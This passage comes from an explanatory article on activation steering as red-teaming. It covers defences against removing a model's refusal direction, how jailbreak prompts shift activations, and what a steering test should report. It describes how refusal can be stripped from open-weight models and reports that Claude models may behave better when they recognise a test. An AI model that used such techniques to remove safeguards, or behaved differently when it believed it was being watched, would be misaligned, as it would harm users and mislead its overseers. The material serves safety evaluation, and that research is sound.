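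The 2024 results were good, but they measured resistance to text attacks. Averaged over direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 19.6%. Ordinary refusal training lowered it to 6.0%, and adding adversarial training lowered it to 1.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The full method also attacked the vectors that represent the input tokens, so these figures don't isolate the effect of attacking later activations.

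Tests in 2025 found that latent adversarial training gave little or no protection when the attacker removed the trained model's own refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, offer a possible reason. They studied Llama 2 7B after an untargeted version of the training, in which the inner step is optimized only to make the desired reply less likely. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in activation differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, so the difference of means captured it more accurately.

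The trained model resisted vectors learned from other models somewhat better. A tester who reuses a vector learned before the training could therefore overestimate how well the model resists steering.

### Training without the refusal direction

A method that needs less compute skips the search in the inner step and removes the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. The model can't compensate by raising the refusal component, because the removal takes away all of it, so the model has to base its refusals on something else.

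Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found evidence that this removal has a similar effect to ordinary jailbreaks. Four kinds of text attack moved activations away from the refusal direction, and they mostly stopped working when the researchers restored the usual refusal component.

During training, they removed the direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests, left others unchanged, and trained the model to refuse both. They also trained on harmless requests without removing the direction. Because training changes the activations, they recomputed the difference of means every four steps. They estimated that the whole procedure took about a tenth as much computation as latent adversarial training.

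They then removed the direction at every layer of the finished models and measured the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three graders:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores changed by less than a percentage point. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, compliance stayed about the same for Llama and Gemma but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral. Ordinary refusal training caused the same drop in Mistral, so removing the direction doesn't seem to be responsible. The trained models remained vulnerable to some text attacks whose language differed from that of the training requests.

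Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, extended the removal to the answer tokens. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with probability p, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. At p = 0.5, it removes the direction from about a quarter of the layer and token combinations. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of 20 to 25 tokens, which addresses the claim that safety training affects only the first few tokens.

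For Llama 3 8B, the choice of p involved a trade-off between resistance and wrongful refusals:

| p | Attack success with the direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the method removes the direction from only 9% of positions, so the model can probably still rely on it at the others. Removing the direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 20.0% to 28.5%, which is a real drawback. However, the requests in this test were chosen because models tend to refuse them, and ordinary refusal training on the same data produced a rate of 39.5%.

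At p = 0.5, Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4% and its conversation rating fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. The protection also varied between models. In the main tests, removing the direction succeeded on 0.0% of requests to the trained Gemma 7B but 36.9% of requests to the trained Llama 2 7B.

Xie and colleagues computed the refusal direction once, before training. When they recomputed it during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, they got much weaker protection, which they attribute to the direction becoming unstable. The two teams used different training settings, so this doesn't show that a fixed direction is always better.

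A third version, called abliteration-resistant tuning, applies the removal at the layer where it does the most damage. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) report that this tuning lowered the attack success rate on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 93% to 49%. They present it as a first attempt that developers can combine with other safeguards.

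### Longer and more varied refusals

Developers can also make refusal harder to remove by changing what the model writes when it refuses. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

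After removing the refusal direction from the weights, they measured how many of 550 harmful questions each model still refused:

| Model | Original, before removal | Original, after removal | Longer refusals, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Before the removal, the trained models refused all the questions, and the training had lowered their MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The removal then damaged their other abilities more than it damaged those of the original models. The trained Llama model lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and 11% of its answers were no longer coherent. This suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

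The refusal rates may overstate how well the method works, because the grader judged whether an answer was safe, so an answer that gave only the neutral overview could count as a refusal. The comparison also doesn't include models trained on short refusals to the same questions, so the extra training could explain part of the improvement.

The varied openings may matter more than the length. A standard refusal starts with the same few words whatever the request, whereas an overview of the topic starts differently each time. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a possible reason why this matters. Training a model to begin a reply with a certain token pushes its final activation towards the vector for that token. If every refusal begins with the same token, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction.

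Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a set of vectors, this is their total squared length divided by the part that lies along their strongest shared direction. For the opening tokens used as training targets, it reduces to a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 70% do, it is about 1.4, and if four openings are equally common, it is 4. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activations, and removing a single direction had less effect. The theory does not address the length of the refusal, so a developer might get some of the benefit from short refusals with varied openings. Testing this on larger models would require training them on short and long refusals with equally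 varied openings.

### A wider comparison

Developers tested most of these methods against only one way of removing refusal. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. Four of the attacks edit refusal out of the weights, and the fifth supplies a compliant opening. The seven defences do not include DeepRefusal or the longer refusals.

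Their own defence, INSEP, makes the refusal direction harder to find. It measures how well the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average refusal components of the two sets, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. With averages of 7 and 3 and variances of 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5, d falls to 0.5, so the sets overlap and the difference of means carries little information about refusal. Training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so it must learn to tell the two sets apart in some other way.

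On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score under attack from 0.50 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model refused 6.4% of harmless requests, up from 5.1%, and its MMLU score stayed the same. INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models, while every other defence scored below the undefended model on at least one.

That overall score also counts wrongful refusals, coherence, direct answers and knowledge. A harm score alone would have been misleading, because one small Llama model scored only 0.003 for harm after latent adversarial training but refused 86% of harmless requests.

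The ranking favours INSEP in some ways. Its training includes compliant openings like those in one of the attacks, and the other defences were run at their published settings. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of five methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival's overall score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, so a defence's poor result can reflect poor tuning. INSEP scored 0.86 at its default settings.

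Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP also resisted directions learned from prompts unrelated to its training data. They didn't test an attacker who optimises a new vector against the defended model, which matters because a model can have several quite different refusal vectors. Most of the attacks they tested removed the refusal component, whereas subtracting a fixed vector can push it well below its normal range. A model that can refuse without the component may not be able to refuse when the component is strongly negative.

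Brief further training on harmful examples defeated every defence in the comparison. Anyone who has the weights can change what the developer trained into them, so these methods can make quick edits less effective but can't make a released model's refusals permanent.

### Models that correct themselves partway through

When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their trained Llama model, it sometimes began its answer in a cheerful, compliant tone and then refused. Some models also recover from steering partway through an answer without being trained to.

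In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and went on to explain probability, although the steering stayed on throughout.

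Restarts were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count misses answers that return to the subject without an explicit restart.

Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same test. Steering also makes the correction harder, since the copy's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time and the steered model's only about half the time.

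It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards. Steered text with no helpful opening scored 8.7 for relevance. When the model was given an on-topic opening as long as its correction, the text that followed scored 30.4, but the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction helps more than ordinary on-topic text, that the act of correcting activates other internal processes, or both. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because they count a restart as a recovery only if it improved the answer, and the comparison texts didn't have to meet that condition.

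They also found 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting these to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling similar random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. The features contribute to recovery but don't account for most of it.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a larger effect, raising successful recovery to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The model was not steered during that training, so training it with steering might work better.

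McKenzie and colleagues didn't test refusal vectors. A harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, so the model may have less reason to restart than it does after a digression about body positions. If models do learn to recover from refusal steering, they may also resist vectors that a developer adds to make them safer.

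## Does failure under steering predict failure in ordinary use?

When Panickssery proposed steering as a form of red-teaming in 2023, she expected it to find weaknesses that prompts could reach too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small push to a model's activations makes it give an answer that it normally refuses to give.
2. Prompts also change activations, and there are far more possible prompts than testers can try.
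3. Some prompt can therefore probably produce the same answer.

She also argued that if no small push produces the answer, this could be a stronger guarantee of safety than a search through prompts.

Two readers replied with reservations. One pointed out that adding a vector requires access to the model's activations, so users couldn't jailbreak GPT-4 this way. For a closed model, a steering result therefore matters to outsiders only if step 3 holds. The other asked how to calibrate the test, so that withstanding a vector of a given strength would indicate how much prompting effort the model would withstand.

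### What jailbreak prompts do to activations

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied how successful jailbreaks change a model's activations. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 kinds of jailbreak and tested the prompts on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind that worked well, they took the mean activation at the last token of the instruction with the jailbreak and subtracted the mean without it. The requests were the same in both cases, so the resulting jailbreak vector represents what the jailbreak's wording adds.

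Researchers added vectors representing the internal change that a jailbreak causes while models processed harmful requests without any jailbreak. The attack success rate ranged from 27% to 93%, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for random vectors. This change can therefore overcome refusal even when the jailbreak text is absent.

Jailbreaks with very different wording also changed the activations in similar ways. The cosine similarity between two jailbreak vectors was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. When Ball and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually one from another kind of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Even a vector from nonsense strings found by an automated search had this effect.

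These results support a link between prompts and steering, but they start from prompts known to work. Panickssery starts from a vector and infers that a working prompt exists. Wollschläger and colleagues came closer to testing that inference when they found text that suppressed one of their trained refusal vectors, although their search also rewarded compliant openings.

A prompt can also succeed with little effect on the tester's chosen vector. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks weakened the harm signal at the end of the instruction, but those that weakened it most weren't the most successful. One role-play jailbreak weakened it relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B and still succeeded on 97% of requests.

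### Do attacks on activations predict prompt attacks?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue for testing language models with attacks on their activations and weights, even when users will only be able to send text. They compare this to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load. They also measured whether such attacks predict the success of prompt attacks.

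Their main experiment tested knowledge rather than refusal. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn dangerous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They applied five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering to each model, and measured how much its accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test recovered.

One of the tampering attacks was close to prompt-only steering. Che and colleagues trained a set of activation changes, limited in magnitude, and applied them at the tokens of the line introducing the questions. The same changes had to work for every question, so the attack couldn't simply force a particular answer.

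Models that were more vulnerable to this attack also tended to be more vulnerable to the best of the five prompt attacks. The same was true of attacks on the input tokens' vectors, removing some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text.

Che and colleagues found that including tampering attacks can improve predictions of how well the most effective prompt attack will succeed. They based each prediction on the results of four attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Squaring these figures suggests that the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. Tampering did not consistently help to predict the success of the average prompt attack.

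The gain may have been small because the prompt attacks were so alike. Their success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so one prompt attack's success rate already predicted another's well. Che and colleagues expect tampering to be more useful when a new attack is unlike the known ones.

But the correlations were weaker for the one attack kept secret from most of the team, which came from the UK AI Security Institute. Only weight removal and harmless fine-tuning still clearly predicted its success. Tampering results were also weak predictors of performance on the institute's own biology test. The evidence for using activation attacks as predictors was therefore weakest in the cases where a tester would most want to rely on them.

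For refusal, Che and colleagues compared nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the best of the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. All the models in both experiments came from the same original model, and many of the 65 were stages of a single training run, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

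The experiments give more support for treating a failed attack as reassuring. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's attack in 60. A model that resists such fine-tuning will probably resist prompts too. But a fixed steering vector, which doesn't change the weights, may be a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

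### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model in a state that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never reproduce steered activations exactly.

The proof starts from the fact that a model with a limited context can read only a finite number of prompts, each of which gives one activation at a given token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activation away from one of these points, and the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. Mishra and colleagues show that this also holds for difference-of-means vectors. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the two activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

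Mishra and colleagues illustrated the result on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a method that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The method recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but found no match even for the first token when the activations were steered. When they instead chose the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering.

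Mishra and colleagues steered every token, including the first. The activation at the first token depends only on that token, so without steering it can take no more values than there are tokens in the vocabulary, which explains the failure to match the steered activation there. At the last template token, attention has drawn on the whole prompt, so the activation can take vastly more values without steering. Steering only that token would still almost never produce an activation that a prompt could match exactly, but some prompt might come much closer.

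A prompt doesn't need to match the steered activations exactly to cause the same behaviour. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever its refusal component is above 5. If steering lowers the component to 3.9, a jailbreak that lowers it to 4.1 also makes the model comply. The theorem applies even to a vector so short that it never changes an answer, so we can't use it to identify which steered behaviours prompts can't cause. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to the steered activations.

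In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one and measured how far the model's activations were from the steered ones. With more examples, the model complied more often, but the distance grew. They conclude that prompting with examples and steering work differently. That may be right, but the distance reflects every change the examples make to the activations, and two activations can be far apart while having the same refusal component.

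Comparing success rates gives more direct evidence against step 3. Mishra and colleagues tested 572 harmful requests with a simple prompt attack that influences how the answer begins, and separately with steering that subtracts a refusal vector. In six ordinary chat models, the prompt attack succeeded on 77% to almost 100% of requests and steering on 98% to 100%. In a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, the prompt attack never succeeded, while steering succeeded on 91%.

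The high rates for the six ordinary models are weak evidence that failure under steering predicts failure in ordinary use, because any two attacks that nearly always work will succeed on mostly the same requests. The trained model is more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that other prompt attacks also rarely worked after this training, so steering can succeed on most requests even when the known prompts almost always fail. However, an untried prompt might still work, and the 91% comes from phrase matching, which can count broken text as a success.

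### One vector, many requests

Korznikov and colleagues showed that random vectors can also make models comply, which further weakens the inference from failure under steering to failure under ordinary prompts. If a random vector of the same size works as well as a refusal vector, the result gives a tester no particular reason to look for a prompt that suppresses refusal.

Disturbing a model's activations can also make it look safer. When Ball and colleagues subtracted random vectors from successful jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 57% and 71%. In one case it fell to 30% because the model broke off after a few words. Without this comparison, a tester who subtracted a jailbreak vector would have credited that vector with the whole reduction.

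The effect of a single vector also varies from one request to the next. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of two-option questions, with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as the steering strength increased. In several sets, the preference fell on almost half the questions.

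Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found such reversals on about a third of the questions across 36 sets, using the same Llama model. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the preference by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is about +1.7, which looks like a success.

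Answer letters explain some of the variation in how well steering vectors work. Tan and colleagues made A and B the target equally often, but some vectors still worked better when the target was A and others when it was B. Balancing the examples cancels the letters' effect on the average difference, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards each letter.

Testers can also estimate a vector's reliability before using it. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved the model's preference the wrong way less often when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. Refusal may meet both conditions, since harmful and harmless requests are usually easy to separate. Neither study tested whether models answered harmful requests in free text, and a preference can move the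 wrong way without changing the answer.

A vector may also work less well when the system prompt changes. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Vectors that had worked well before usually still worked, but on average less well, especially in Qwen. They transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. A refusal test under one system prompt may therefore be weak evidence about a product in which each business writes its own.

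### When no push works

Testers can easily find no effect because they tried the wrong vector. Young's results for Gemma-4-31B show that a single failed attempt can be misleading.

A prompt can also change activations in ways that a fixed vector can't, because its effects span many tokens and layers and depend on the request. Yu and colleagues trained models to withstand removal of the refusal direction, but the models were still vulnerable to some text attacks. To support a claim of safety, a tester would need to try several kinds of vector at different layers and positions, and preferably optimise a separate perturbation for each request, as latent adversarial training does.

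Even after a thorough search, the calibration question remains. A tester could answer it by measuring, across many models, the smallest steering strength that ends refusal and the number of attempts skilled attackers need to find a working prompt. If the two were closely related, a tester could use a steering result to roughly estimate prompting effort. Che and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing success rates, but they didn't measure this relationship.

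For now, the shifts that known jailbreaks cause can serve as a reference for steering strength. Suppose jailbreaks typically lower a model's refusal component from 7 to 4. Prompts can then produce a shift of 3, so if the model fails when steered by that amount, it is worth searching for a prompt that causes the same failure. A failure that appears only when the model is steered by 30 may have no counterpart in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show how hard a prompt would be to find, since one jailbreak may take a minute to write and another with the same effect may take weeks.

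### Who can add the vector?

If a model's weights are open, an attacker can subtract the vector directly, so a failure under steering is one that someone can cause in practice, whether or not a prompt could also cause it. Passing the test offers limited reassurance, because the same attacker can fine-tune the model. In experiments by Che and colleagues, 16 or fewer fine-tuning steps undid every unlearning method that left the model useful.

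When users can only send text to a closed model, a failure under steering is a reason to search for a prompt that causes the same failure, but the developer shouldn't report the steering success rate as a jailbreak rate. Mishra and colleagues recommend publishing success rates for prompts and steering separately. The steering result would become directly relevant if someone stole the weights.

Some hosted services let customers steer a model without giving them its weights. Customers may only be able to choose from a list of features, as in the Goodfire service that Korznikov and colleagues tested, and not add vectors of their own. Steering is part of ordinary use on such a service, so the provider can test for failures in ordinary use by testing the features and strengths it offers. The tests should include jailbreak prompts, because customers also control the text. The provider can also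 limit the strength of a feature that weakens refusal, or withdraw the feature.

### How developers use steering before release

Developers can steer their own closed models, and Anthropic describes such tests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Tests may also fail to predict ordinary use because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. In most of its steering tests, Anthropic tries to suppress that recognition.

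Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers two kinds of test from 2025: honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and audits over several turns of conversation. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. Sparse-autoencoder features related to testing, including one for AI safety, also became more active. The researchers then steered the model along these features.

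Mishra and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that suppressing its evaluation awareness increased unsafe behaviour, to 8% in one trial. That figure comes from a single vector and from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves with real users.

In February 2026, Anthropic used the approach on a wider range of tests for Claude Opus 4.6, including automated audits, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere.

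Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than the usual tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may help the model recognise misuse. In that case, the vector removes a safeguard that would still work with real users, and the steered test makes the model look worse than it is. The blogger says this shouldn't be hard to check. One could compare steered and unsteered answers to misuse attempts that the model doesn't mistake for tests.

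A steered model may also still recognise a test that it never mentions. According to the blog post, steering made Opus 4.6 mention being tested less often but may not have had much effect on unexpressed awareness. Anthropic's interpretability researchers separately translated the model's activations into text and found cases where it seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with three vectors built from contrasting examples. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest overall.

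Anthropic has also used steering to test whether internal states affect behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes emotion vectors built from stories about characters who feel each emotion. Steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with negative ones reduced them. This is evidence that the vectors influence such actions, but it doesn't show how often the model would take them without steering, because the experimenters chose how strongly to apply each vector.

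### What a steering test should report

Readers can't interpret the strength α without knowing how long the vector and the activations are. A more useful figure is the relative strength:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (average length of h)

If v has a length of 2, α is −5 and the activations have an average length of 40, the relative strength is 10/40, or 0.25. The average should come from the tokens and layer being steered. If the tester tried several strengths, the report should include the results for all of them and whether the tester chose the final strength using separate requests.

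The report should list the exact token positions, since "response-only" may or may not include the template tokens after the request. If the test is a conversation, readers also need to know when steering stopped and whether the software kept the cache computed during steering.

A report of a success rate should name the grader and include a separate measure of coherence, preferably with a human check of some steered answers. It should also give the number of requests. If a steered model answers 3 of 10 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it answers 30 of 100, the interval is about 21% to 40%. Results for individual requests are also useful, because a vector can make a model answer some requests it would otherwise refuse and refuse others it would otherwise answer.

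A random-vector control should use the same vector length, layer, tokens, requests and grader as the steering test. It should also include many random vectors, since a single one may be unusually effective or ineffective.

An invented example shows how much the control can matter. A tester subtracts a refusal vector from a closed model, and the number of harmful requests it answers rises from 4 of 200 (2%) to 60 (30%). The tester concludes that the model's refusals depend on this vector and recommends searching for prompts that suppress it.

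A colleague then repeats the test with 20 random vectors:

| Intervention | Harmful requests answered, if the vector matters | Harmful requests answered, if disturbance explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 2% |
| Random vectors, average | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal vector | 30% | 30% |

If the random vectors average 3%, the direction of the refusal vector accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the tester's recommendation is reasonable. If they average 26%, the refusal vector adds only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 200 requests. The original 30% would then give the developer little reason to expect that some prompt will work by suppressing refusal. For a model with open weights, the 30% would still be a serious failure if the answers were coherent, because an attacker can add a random vector as easily as the refusal vector.
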